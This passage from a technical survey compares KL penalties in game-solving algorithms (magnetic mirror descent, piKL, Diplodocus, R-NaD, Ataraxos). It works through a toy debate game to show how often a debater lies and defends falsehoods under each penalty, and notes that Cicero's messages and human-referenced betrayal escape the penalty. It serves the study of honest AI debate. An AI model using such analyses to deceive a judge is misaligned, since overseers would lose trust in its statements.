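Taking logarithms makes this easier to read. Let π\* be the single-decision solution for the current action values, proportional to ρ(a)·exp(Qₜ(a)/α). Up to a constant,

log πₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)·log πₜ + s·log π\*, where s = αη/(1 + αη).

Each update therefore closes a fraction s of the gap between the current policy and π\*, measured in log-odds. With α = 1 and η = 0.1, s is one eleventh. The updates stop changing the policy only when it equals π\* at every decision, and this condition does not depend on η. With a uniform reference, this fixed point is the agent QRE.

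The magnet keeps the player near ρ, and its pull towards this fixed point also damps cycles. Without it, two players who keep adjusting to each other in a game like rock-paper-scissors tend to cycle or move further and further from equilibrium.

Magnetic mirror descent can also run on the sequence form, with dilated entropy as the measure of distance. Each step then adjusts a player's whole strategy using counterfactual values, and the fixed point is the normal-form QRE. Which of the two equilibria a program finds therefore depends on how it represents the strategy, how it measures distance and which kind of value it uses.

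### What was proved and what was observed

Sokota and colleagues proved convergence only for the sequence-form version. If η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute value of any payoff entry, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα at every step. With α = 0.1, L = 1 and the largest allowed η, the distance halves about every 70 steps. The guarantee also covers non-uniform references.

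The proof requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, which the sequence form provides. Action values at one decision depend on products of probabilities at later ones, so the proof doesn't apply when each decision is penalized separately. The paper lists convergence in that case as future work.

The experiments used four small games from OpenSpiel, a library of games for research: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and Dark Hex on a 2×2 board, where players connect opposite edges without seeing each other's stones. The smallest has 54 positions and the largest 9,300, not counting chance moves and final positions. Gambit, an established program for computing equilibria, supplied reference solutions, but it could compute the normal-form QRE only for Kuhn poker and Dark Hex. For the two larger games, Sokota and colleagues instead measured how much the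 players could still gain in the penalized game. The sequence-form version converged exponentially fast in all four games, as the theorem guarantees.

The per-decision version, with η = α/10, also reached the agent QRE in every game and at every penalty strength tested. Its distance to Gambit's solution sometimes rose, but over long stretches it fell roughly exponentially. This is good evidence that the method converges in small two-player zero-sum games with uniform references, but it doesn't guarantee convergence in a long debate with an honest reference, where the policy starts out giving some moves very little probability.

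### From small games to the 2025 re-evaluation

Action values come directly from simulated play, so the per-decision version fits easily into ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Sokota and colleagues built a version by modifying PPO, the standard general-purpose algorithm, and let the penalty strength and step size fall during training. They tested it on 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, two games that hide the opponent's moves, by training an opponent to beat each finished program. After 10 million steps, this opponent scored an average of 0.20 and 0.15 per game against magnetic mirror descent, where 1 means that it always wins. It scored 1.00 and 0.90 against PPO, which did worse than a program playing at random would have.

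However, PPO had run on its default settings, and Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that these settings caused its poor results. Like magnetic mirror descent, PPO maximises payoff, rewards randomness and limits the size of each step, though by somewhat different means. Its bonus for randomness is usually smaller than the one magnetic mirror descent used. PPO normally adds this bonus alongside the estimated value of a move rather than to the rewards, so it also has a per-decision penalty, with a uniform reference.

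Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games with about 6 to 27 million information sets each. They wrote code that takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds to compute exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against a policy, so they didn't have to train an opponent to estimate it. They first tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. The comparison took 7,000 training runs and over 345,000 CPU hours.

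The three general-purpose policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) performed about equally well, and none of the four specialised algorithms beat them. Three of those four adapt older game-solving methods to deep learning. The fourth is R-NaD, the Stratego algorithm, which puts its penalty into the rewards. R-NaD and NFSP, one of the three adaptations, matched or came near the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse.

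Four of the five games are variations on Tic-Tac-Toe and Hex, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only one version of each specialised method. Sokota is a co-author, and the team had predicted the result before tuning the competing methods. They acknowledge the problem and published every run. Within these limits, I would trust the comparison as a measure of how hard the programs were to beat, but it doesn't show how well a per-decision penalty keeps a player close to a reference worth preserving.

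### The small debate under the per-decision penalty

Debater A decides about the defence first, because the value of the opening depends on it. This choice is the same as in a debate that starts at the challenge, so A defends 60% of the time.

A false opening is then worth 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 more than an honest one. The reference odds of 1 to 99 become exp(1.5) to 99, so A opens falsely 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% under the whole-strategy penalty. False defences are also more frequent than the 11% under that penalty, so the share of debates in which A defends a falsehood rises about twentyfold, from 0.06% to 1.3%.

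Under the per-decision rule, the false opening's advantage of 1.5 includes the full gain from later lying but none of the KL penalty for it. A policy that defends 60% of the time is 2.1 nats from the reference at that decision. B challenges half of the false openings, so the average later penalty per false opening is 1.05 nats. Subtracting this would reduce the opening's advantage to 0.45.

As a result, A's strategy does not maximize any overall objective that combines payoff and KL along the play, even though each decision is optimal given the others. A's average payoff is 0.065 per debate, while the KL at the decisions it reaches adds up to 0.076 nats. If that KL were subtracted from its payoff, A would do better by copying the reference.

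### Dividing one decision into two

The same omission makes the outcome depend on where one decision ends and the next begins. Suppose a debater can be honest, tell a weak lie or tell a strong lie, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 5. The reference gives these moves probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. With α = 1, the debater tells the strong lie 1.5% of the time if it picks among all three moves at once. If it first decides whether to lie and then which lie to tell, it tells the strong lie 10% of the time, even though the reference, the payoffs and the possible outcomes are the same.

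In the two-step version, the penalty for the strong lie looks small at the second decision, where the reference picks it one time in a hundred. The lie's payoff then counts toward the value of the first decision. Under either weighted penalty, the two versions agree because the KL penalties of the two steps add up to the KL penalty of the single choice.

McKelvey and Palfrey noticed this sort of dependence in the original model. Game theorists often assume that inessential changes to a game tree should not affect play. The agent QRE violates this invariance principle in systematic ways, and McKelvey and Palfrey show that the violations match some of the experimental results of Schotter and co-authors from 1994. This counts in the model's favour as a description of people, since how a choice is laid out may well affect how they make it. It is awkward for a debater, though, because a per-decision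 penalty of the same strength would permit different amounts of lying depending on whether a turn is treated as one decision or as hundreds of small ones.

### Decisions that play rarely reaches

The per-decision penalty has the same strength α at every decision, so A's defence doesn't depend on how often B challenges. If B challenged only one false opening in a hundred, A would still defend 60% of the time, compared with 1.05% under the whole-strategy penalty. A would open falsely 2.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% under the whole-strategy penalty, so the two penalties would differ almost entirely in how often A defends after a challenge.

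Conversely, at a rare decision where honesty gives a higher reward, the player lies less than the reference does, and the difference is as large as it would be at a common decision.

This lets a player compute the policy for one decision when it comes up. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) simulate many continuations from the current decision, average the results to get action values, and apply one magnetic mirror descent update there. The method doesn't require solving the decisions the player might have faced instead, or knowing how likely this one was. It does require a belief about what the opponent is hiding, which depends on earlier play. Three extensions of the method, including one that also updates the player's own future decisions, converged to the agent QRE in their tests as well.

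A program that learns from complete games may take a long time to reach the same policy at a decision that rarely comes up. In their 2022 experiments, Sokota and colleagues imitated learning from sampled play by multiplying the step size at each decision by the probability of reaching it. This doesn't change the fixed point, but it makes the steps near the bottom of the tree tiny, so in Leduc poker they compensated with a step size 500 times as large.

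The small debate shows how slow this can be. Suppose A starts at its reference, with η = 0.1, and updates the defence only after B challenges a false opening. Even with exact action values, A needs 25 updates before it defends 49% of the time, and about 50 to reach 59%. At first, B challenges a false opening in only one debate out of 200, so the first 25 updates take a few thousand debates. During those debates, A will look more honest under challenge than it will eventually be with this penalty.

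## Anchoring each turn to human play in Diplomacy

The tests of magnetic mirror descent kept players close to random play, which is not worth preserving for its own sake. In agents for the board game Diplomacy, the reference is a neural network that imitates people. Researchers have compared these agents with human players at several penalty strengths and entered them in games against people. This work provides evidence on how closely the agents follow the reference and what they gain by departing from it.

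Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. On each turn, all players secretly write an order for every unit they own, then reveal their orders together. A unit can support another player's unit, and players seldom make much progress without such help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their orders. A player who gains 18 centres wins. Otherwise, each player's share of the score is proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% of the score.

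### One turn of piKL

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method called piKL. It adds a penalty to Hedge, an older method that looks for equilibria through repeated simulated play. The reference ρ is a network trained to predict the orders in human games, and each player's objective for the current turn is its expected payoff minus α·KL(π‖ρ). The agent plans afresh every turn:

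1. The reference network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Every player draws one set from its current policy, and a second network estimates the scores that would follow.
3. Each player works out what each of its candidates would have earned against the others' draws, adds this to a running average Q̄(a), and updates its policy.
4. After 512 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the agent draws its real orders from the average of its policies.

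The update in step 3 is

π(a) ∝ exp[(Q̄(a) + α·log ρ(a))/(α + κ)],

where κ is a temperature that falls towards zero as the rounds go by. At first it keeps the policies spread out, because the averages are still unreliable. Once κ is negligible, the formula becomes ρ(a)·exp(Q̄(a)/α), the usual solution for a single decision.

A whole set of orders counts as one move, so the KL covers a player's full turn however many units the player has. The reference also limits the agent's options, because the agent can only choose orders that the network proposes in step 1, whatever the value of α.

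Jacob and colleagues proved that the average policy ends up at most D/α nats from the reference, where D is the largest possible reward. This guarantee is weak at the penalty strengths they used. With α = 0.1 and a maximum score of 1, it allows 10 nats, enough for a player to always choose a move that the reference makes once in 22,000 times. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how close the agents stay.

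### Closeness and playing strength

Jacob and colleagues measured closeness to human play by checking how often a policy's most likely order for a unit matched the human's order in 226 games kept out of training. They measured strength by playing one piKL agent against six copies of the reference network, in about 700 games per setting. They also placed the piKL agent in a mixed pool with seven other agents.

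| Penalty strength α | Score against six copies of the reference | Score in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Reference network alone | 14.3% | 8–10% |
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| No penalty (Hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% |

At α = 0.1, the agent matched human orders as often as the reference did and scored about 1.5 times as much. At α = 0.001, it outscored the unpenalized agent when playing against copies of the reference, and matched human orders about 6% more often. In the mixed pool, its lead over the unpenalized agent was within the margin of error.

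A penalty can raise the agent's score because every player in the simulated rounds has one. So α also determines how human-like the agent expects the other players to be, and expecting human replies helps it plan against human-like opponents. This benefit depends on the agent needing other players' help. In chess, where players don't need each other's help, the penalized program's win rate against the network it started from rose each time the penalty was reduced, from 72% at the strongest setting to 94% at the weakest. The figures for Go were nearly the same.

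By contrast, agreement with strong chess players' moves rose from 53.2% with the network alone to 54.3% at a moderate penalty, where the program also won 88% of its games. Strong players look ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves misses some of what they see by doing so. The policy that best matched human moves was therefore not the one closest to the reference in KL.

The chess and Go programs search several moves ahead and apply the penalty at every position they examine. They use the KL in the opposite direction, from ρ to π. The penalty's strength is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits to the position, so positions that the search rarely visits stay closer to the reference, much as they would under a whole-strategy penalty. But if play reaches such a position, a new search starts from it with a full budget of visits, and the penalty weakens.

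The most complete figures comparing closeness to human play with playing strength come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The maximum score is 25. Payoffs are much larger than in Diplomacy, so values of α are not comparable between the two games.

| Penalty strength α | Agreement with human moves | Score when both players use the method |
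|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Reference network alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

With α = 2, the players lost about one percentage point of agreement and more than doubled their score. Much of this gain came from avoiding the blunders that the reference makes when it samples moves from its predicted distribution. If it always takes its most likely move instead, it scores 19.7 by itself.

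Matching people move by move does not guarantee the same results over many moves. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used piKL to model people building houses in a computer game. With the setting that best predicted individual actions, the model had finished 65% of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. With a weaker penalty for departing from the imitation network, it predicted actions slightly less well but finished 75%.

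### Whether the values include later penalties

Which of the three rules an agent follows depends on what its estimated payoffs contain. The original piKL agent gets its estimates from a network trained on human games, so they predict what happens if everyone plays like humans from then on. A player who copied the reference policy for the rest of the game would incur no further KL penalty, so leaving later penalties out of the estimates makes no difference. The estimates are still wrong, because the agent will plan again next turn and depart from the reference again.

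In the small debate, if A used estimates of this kind, it would expect to defend a challenged lie only 1% of the time. It would therefore value a false opening at 0.025 and open falsely 1.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reference. Once challenged, though, A would plan again and defend the lie 60% of the time.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained the payoff estimates on the agent's own games instead. Their agent, Diplodocus, adapts the training of an earlier one called DORA, which had learned by playing itself without human data or a penalty. At each step, training moves the estimated value V(s) of a position s towards

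r(s) + γ·Σₐ σ(a)·V(s′),

where r is the game's own reward, σ gives the probability of each combination of orders after the piKL search, s′ is the position that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The penalty shapes σ, but nothing subtracts it from r or V. Bakhtin and colleagues kept DORA's loss functions unchanged, and none of the differences in training that they list adds a KL term.

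Diplodocus therefore follows the per-decision rule. A whole-play penalty would subtract the expected KL from the target for V. A whole-strategy penalty would also make α depend on how likely the other players' moves were to lead to the position, which Diplodocus ignores when it begins each search. In the small debate, training like Diplodocus's would teach A that it will defend its lies, and false openings would rise from 1.0% to the 4.3% given in the previous section.

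Results in practice also depend on whose play the values describe. When Bakhtin and colleagues ran their new search with networks trained only on human games, it did little better than plain Hedge, but it did much better with the networks from self-play.

### Drawing the penalty strength from a distribution

piKL uses a single α both to predict the other players and to choose the agent's own moves. Bakhtin and colleagues separated these uses. In each simulated round, every player draws its α from a distribution, as if it could be one of several types of person, some more conventional and some more calculating. When the search ends, the agent plays the policy for a low α, while the other players' policies in the search still reflect uncertainty about the agent's type.

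In play, the possible penalty strengths α were 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, and Diplodocus used 0.0001 for itself. At that strength, the penalty barely restrains it. Suppose one set of orders is a thousand times as likely as another under the reference policy. At α = 0.1, the less likely set would have to be worth 69 percentage points more of the score for the agent to play both equally often. At α = 0.0001, an advantage of 0.07 points would be enough. Bakhtin and colleagues raised the agent's own α to 0.01 for the first turn because they wanted varied and human-like openings.

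The reference affects Diplodocus mostly through the agent's predictions of other players' moves and the positions it trained on. Its candidate orders are less restricted to human-like moves than the original piKL agent's, because they come from a network trained in self-play that proposes both human-like and more calculating moves.

### The tournament with human players

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus. Both included a human-like type with α = 0.1. The other type had α = 0.0001 in Diplodocus-Low and α = 0.01 in Diplodocus-High. In a population of artificial agents, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High scored 28%. BRBot, which was trained with no penalty and played against copies of the human reference during training, scored 18%, and DORA scored 13%. Five of the eight opponents in that population used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which may have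 favoured it.

The tournament was a more independent test. It had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. In each game, one agent played against six anonymous humans, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid participants by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion.

| Player | Rank among 43 with at least five games | Average score | Games |
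|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranks use Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents and starting countries, and the margins are one standard error. A contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The results put Diplodocus at expert level among these players, but Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the results don't prove it is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. DORA's low score is good evidence that ignoring human conventions hurts an agent playing among humans. The evidence that an agent gains from a penalty on its own moves is much weaker, because BRBot was trained without one and finished only four points behind.

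### Which moves left the human reference

During training, DORA's policy drifted away from human moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves well. But this agreement with human moves was averaged over positions from human games. An agent that has made an unusual move may reach positions that are rare in those games, where its behaviour could differ much more from human play. The imitation network that serves as the reference is also less reliable in such positions, because it had few examples of them to learn from.

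The best account of individual departures from human play comes from three expert players, who reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. One said that Diplodocus-Low made moves that were stronger than a person's but that no one would expect from a person. Another called the same agent very weak and complained that it sent forces too far from home, such as an English force in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. An expert also noticed that the agent seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning cooperation before it could pay off. Either planning each turn afresh or the values the agent had learned could produce this behavior.

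Diplodocus-High had the opposite fault. It kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined, and one expert described it as a boring human. All three experts chose one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest and one as the most human-like, but they disagreed about which. Their comments show that departures from human play included both good moves and blunders, but there were too few games to tell how often either occurred or whether departures were concentrated in rare positions.

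### Seven players and a dishonest reference

Diplomacy is only partly comparable to debate because it has seven players, so an agent can profit from being predictable to possible allies. A debater in a zero-sum game has no allies, and when the judge rewards a lie, staying close to an honest reference lowers the debater's score. The chess and Go results are a better guide to this trade-off between staying close to the reference and scoring well than the finding that a mild penalty improved play in Diplomacy.

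Human play is not an honest reference either. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) describes the game as a mix of teamwork and betrayal, and a penalty for departing from human play preserves the betrayal along with the teamwork. How closely an agent's play matches the reference therefore doesn't show whether the agent is honest.

Cicero, which plays the full game with conversation, comes closer to debate. Players negotiate in private messages, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team, 2022) notes that no agreement is binding and anyone may be lying. Meta AI explains that Cicero first predicts everyone's orders from the conversation so far, then uses piKL to look for better orders that stay close to those predictions. Because the predictions serve as the reference, a promise in a message can change it.

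But this penalty applies to Cicero's orders, not to its messages. A separate language model, trained on human messages, writes those from the orders Cicero plans for itself and the recipient. In a debate the statements are the moves, so a penalty meant to keep a debater honest has to apply to the text.

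## Penalizing the play that occurs: regularized rewards in Stratego and policy-gradient solvers

Diplodocus leaves the KL penalty out of the rewards it learns from, so it chooses its moves each turn without accounting for later penalties. DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for the board game Stratego, includes the penalty in the rewards. The value of an early move then reflects the later penalties it leads to, which makes this a whole-play penalty.

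### Charging the mover and crediting the opponent

DeepNash relies on a method that Perolat, Munos and colleagues presented in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020). They wanted to stop learning programs from cycling as they do in rock-paper-scissors, and proved that a standard learning rule has the same flaw in zero-sum games with many moves and hidden information. If the equilibrium gives every move some probability, the strategies keep returning close to where they started and never settle.

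Their remedy changes the rewards. When a player makes move a at decision I, that player pays

α·log(π(a|I)/ρ(a|I)),

and the opponent receives the same amount. For a move that the player makes less often than the reference does, the amount is negative, so the opponent pays the mover. Take a reference that lies one time in a hundred and a player who now lies 60% of the time. With α = 1, the player pays 4.1 for each lie and gets 0.9 back for each honest move. The average payment is 2.1, which is the KL divergence at that decision.

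Over a whole game, player A therefore maximizes

payoff − α·(KL at A's decisions) + α·(KL at B's decisions),

where each local KL counts in proportion to its full reach. Every payment goes from one player to the other, so the game stays zero-sum. Perolat and colleagues proved that it then has exactly one equilibrium and that learning approaches it exponentially fast. The guaranteed speed is proportional to α times the smallest probability with which the opponent and chance let play reach any decision. Rarely reached decisions can therefore slow learning down a great deal, though they don't change where it ends.

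The same paper has a second version of the penalty, which divides the mover's penalty by the opponent's and chance's part of the reach and gives the opponent nothing. This leaves only the player's own reach as the weight, so the result is close to the whole-strategy penalty, except that the sum runs over nodes instead of information sets. In one-card poker with 13 cards, a player cannot tell apart the 12 cards the opponent might hold, so the local KL counts 12 times. The guaranteed speed no longer depends on rare decisions. However, a program that learns from sampled games would have to divide by very small probabilities, so Perolat and colleagues considered the first version better suited to sampling.

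### Later penalties in earlier decisions

To see how the whole-play rule affects a single decision, hold the opponent's strategy fixed and leave out the credit for the moment. At the player's last decision, let G(I,a) be the expected payoff after move a. The usual solution applies: the player chooses a with probability proportional to ρ(a|I)·exp(G(I,a)/α), and the decision is worth

V(I) = α·log Σₐ ρ(a|I)·exp(G(I,a)/α).

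This value is the average payoff minus the KL penalty at I. One decision earlier,

G(I,a) = expected payoff from play that ends before the player moves again + Σ P(J|I,a)·V(J),

where the sum runs over the player's possible next decisions J, and P(J|I,a) is the probability that the opponent and chance lead there. The player again chooses in proportion to ρ(a|I)·exp(G(I,a)/α), and the same step repeats up to the start of the game. Since V(J) already includes the penalty at J, each earlier move loses value in proportion to the KL that it brings about on average.

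In the small debate with α = 1, debater A defends a challenged falsehood 60% of the time, because this is A's last decision and no later penalties exist. Being challenged is worth

log(0.99·exp(−1) + 0.01·exp(4)) = −0.09.

After a challenge, the KL penalty of 2.1 slightly exceeds A's average payoff of 2.0, so a false opening is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.09) = 0.45. The reference odds of 1 to 99 become exp(0.45) to 99, so A opens falsely 1.6% of the time.

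| Penalty | False openings | False defences if challenged | Debates with a defended falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-strategy | 1.1% | 11% | 0.06% |
| Whole-play | 1.6% | 60% | 0.47% |
| Per-decision | 4.3% | 60% | 1.3% |

A's average payoff minus the KL it incurs is now +0.006 per debate, compared with −0.011 under the per-decision rule. The improvement comes entirely from A opening falsely less often. Once B challenges, the whole-play penalty restrains A no more than the per-decision penalty does. This remains true when challenges are rare. If B challenged only one false opening in a hundred, A would open falsely 2.6% of the time and would still defend 60% of the time.

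### What the credit for the opponent's KL rewards

In the small debate B's behaviour is fixed, so A receives no credit for it. The credit matters once B also learns. Suppose B either lets a false opening pass, for a payoff of −1, or challenges it, for a payoff of 4, and the debate then ends. A's payoffs are the negatives of B's, and an honest opening gives both players 0. Under its reference policy, B challenges only one false opening in a hundred.

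With α = 1, B learns to challenge 60% of false openings, and a false opening loses A 2.0 on average. But B is now 2.1 nats away from its reference, and A receives that divergence as credit, so a false opening is worth +0.09 in A's modified rewards. If A's reference makes false openings 1% of the time, A makes them 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.14% without the credit. The credit therefore makes A lie eight times as often, even though B now challenges most of the lies.

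A would still prefer an opponent who sticks to the lax reference, since a false opening would then earn 0.95. B departs from its reference only when it gains more than the KL penalty, so the credit never fully makes up for A's loss. Among openings with the same average payoff, though, A prefers those that push B furthest from its reference. If B's reference is an honest debater, A gains from creating situations that tempt B to lie.

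Removing the credit also has a disadvantage. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward by penalizing only the mover. Without the credit, the two players' rewards no longer sum to zero, because each player's moves affect how often the other reaches a penalized decision. Neither of the convergence proofs by Perolat and colleagues covers that case as it stands.

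Designers don't face this choice under the whole-strategy penalty. B's penalty is α·Σ x(J)·KL(J), where x(J) contains only B's own probabilities. A cannot change this sum, so adding it to A's reward adds a constant and doesn't change A's best strategy. The per-decision rule also avoids the problem, by keeping all KL out of the values that the players respond to.

### A moving reference and DeepNash

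The equilibrium of the modified game depends on the reference, but Perolat and colleagues wanted a Nash equilibrium of the original game. They started with uniformly random play as the reference, solved the modified game, made the solution the new reference, and repeated. They proved that this converges if every Nash equilibrium gives all moves some probability, and conjectured that it converges even without that condition. Later papers call the method regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD.

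Such a penalty stabilizes learning but does not preserve the first reference. In the small debate with α = 1, A opens falsely 1.6% of the time after the first round. If A's strategy becomes the new reference after each round, this rises to 13% after the second round, 65% after the third and 96% after the fourth. The reference would have to stay fixed to keep a debater honest.

DeepNash combined R-NaD with a large neural network. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces, whose types are hidden from the opponent at the start, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. More than 10³³ arrangements are possible. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a website in 2022, against opponents well below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and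 lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### Stratego and related games after DeepNash

Sokota and colleagues built a successor called Ataraxos, which they trained for less than $8,000. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

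Ataraxos uses a per-decision penalty for its moves, not the whole-play rule. The penalty is "myopic", meaning that each move is penalized only for its own KL. The reference picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. Choosing uniformly among all legal moves would favour Scouts, which can cross many squares at once. For the initial arrangement, Ataraxos rewards entropy instead, and its network predicts how much entropy the pieces still to be placed will add. Such a prediction is needed only if later randomness counts towards the value of earlier placements. The opponent does nothing between placements, so the whole-play and whole-strategy rules coincide in this phase.

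The two programs differ in too many other ways for their records to show which penalty is better. Sokota and colleagues attribute Ataraxos's success mainly to matching the size of its updates to the strength of the penalty, and to lowering both during training. When they weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable and often easy to exploit, and it stopped learning.

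Ataraxos also searches before each move by simulating games from its current position and making one more magnetic mirror descent update. This update has separate penalties for departing from the trained network and from the random reference. With both penalties, the program's Elo rating was 2218, compared with 2095 for the network without search. Removing the random-reference penalty lowered the rating to 2174. Removing the trained-network penalty lowered it to 1733, because the search then exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents don't share.

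*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps R-NaD's changing reference but moves the KL penalty from the rewards into the program's objective. The paper defines the penalty as an average over the decisions that play reaches, so on paper it is a whole-play penalty. In code, the result depends on what the program differentiates. If it differentiates only the local KL at the decisions in its latest games, and not the effect of earlier moves on which decisions came up, those earlier moves aren't penalized for later KL. The program then follows the per-decision rule, even though the formula has full-reach weights.

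Yu and colleagues' results also help explain why R-NaD did badly in the comparison by Rudolph and co-authors. In matches of Liar's Dice, poker and Battleship, NashPG beat standard R-NaD by an average of 0.10 to 0.16 per game. But when Yu and colleagues kept R-NaD's rewards and replaced its unusual update rule with PPO, most of the gap disappeared in the larger games. This suggests that putting the penalty into the rewards was not R-NaD's main weakness in those games. In the two smallest poker games, the change could make R-NaD worse.

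R-NaD remains in use. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies it to Liar's Poker with more than two players, where its convergence guarantee doesn't hold. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, run it inside a learned simulation of the game, which reduces the number of real games needed early in training. But strong play doesn't require a KL penalty in the rewards. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded their agent only for winning or losing, and it beat the strategy game's two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

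### Estimating the penalty from sampled games

A program that learns from complete games can estimate the whole-play penalty more easily than the whole-strategy penalty. Liu and colleagues show the difference by writing the two kinds of regularizer side by side. Let φ be a function that measures the distance from a reference at one decision, such as negative entropy for a uniform reference. Then

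dilated regularizer = Σ x(I)·φ(π(·|I)),

bidilated regularizer = Σ x(I)·c(I)·φ(π(·|I)).

A sampled game visits decision I with probability x(I)·c(I). If the program adds up φ over the decisions it visits and averages over many games, each decision gets its bidilated weight. To estimate the dilated sum from the same games, the program has to divide φ at each visited decision by c(I), a correction called importance sampling.

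Suppose a player always heads for a certain decision, but the opponent and chance let play reach it only once in 10,000 games. When the sums are estimated from sampled games, that visit gets a weight of 10,000 in the dilated sum and 1 in the bidilated sum. The smaller weight gives the program no more information about the rare decision, and its estimate of that term has the same relative uncertainty. But it keeps a single rare visit from overwhelming the rest of the batch, which matters when one neural network learns from all the decisions together.

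Some solvers avoid importance sampling by trying all of a player's own moves and sampling everyone else's. Liu and colleagues calculate that in Stratego this would require visiting more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets per update, whereas a full game visits at most about 4,000.

Their own algorithm, QFR, samples a game and works back through it. At each decision, it takes the final payoff, subtracts the player's own later regularizer terms and adds the opponent's, as DeepNash's rewards do. It keeps a minimum probability on every move so that no decision becomes unreachable. They proved that at least one of the strategies it produces in T updates is close to the regularized equilibrium, at a distance that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the last strategy. It also requires higher learning rates for decisions deeper in the tree, so that early decisions change slowly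 while later ones adjust to them. In the experiments, a single learning rate worked for all decisions.

The tests used the same four small games as the first tests of magnetic mirror descent, with 100 runs per method. QFR was harder to exploit than magnetic mirror descent, two versions of counterfactual regret minimization and BalancedOMD in all four games. A fifth competitor, BalancedFTRL, narrowly beat it in Liar's Dice, with an exploitability of 0.167 against 0.174. These results are good evidence that full-reach weights work with sampled games in small trees. They don't isolate the effect of the weights, because QFR also predicts the next update from the last one, and Liu and colleagues credit that feature for its lead over magnetic mirror descent.

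Masaka and colleagues also reduce the noise, by reversing the direction of the KL. A move then changes the player's reward by α·(ρ(a|I) − π(a|I))/π(a|I). The average of this change over the player's moves is Σρ − Σπ, which is always zero. Later decisions therefore add nothing to the value of earlier ones, and the noise from later penalties can disappear. But this also removes the defining feature of the whole-play rule, because each decision is now penalized only for its own departure. The ordinary direction did as well or better in most of their test games, though the reversed one did better in Leduc poker.

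### When separate solutions fit together

In the small debate, A defends 60% of the time whether one solves the whole game or only the part after the challenge. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) proved in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the two solutions match in general for penalties like DeepNash's. They can differ when there is no penalty.

Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose a program takes this mixture as fixed for the first player and solves the second player's choice separately. Every reply then averages zero and is a best reply, so the program might settle on always playing scissors. A first player who noticed could switch to rock and win 2 points every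 time.

A small penalty leaves only one solution. With a uniform reference and α = 0.1, the equilibrium mixture for both players is 41.3% rock, 38.6% paper and 20.1% scissors. Against it, rock earns 0.017, paper earns 0.010 and scissors loses 0.055. Dividing these small payoffs by 0.1 and applying the exponential formula gives the same mixture again. The first player's slight departure from the Nash mixture is enough to determine the second player's reply.

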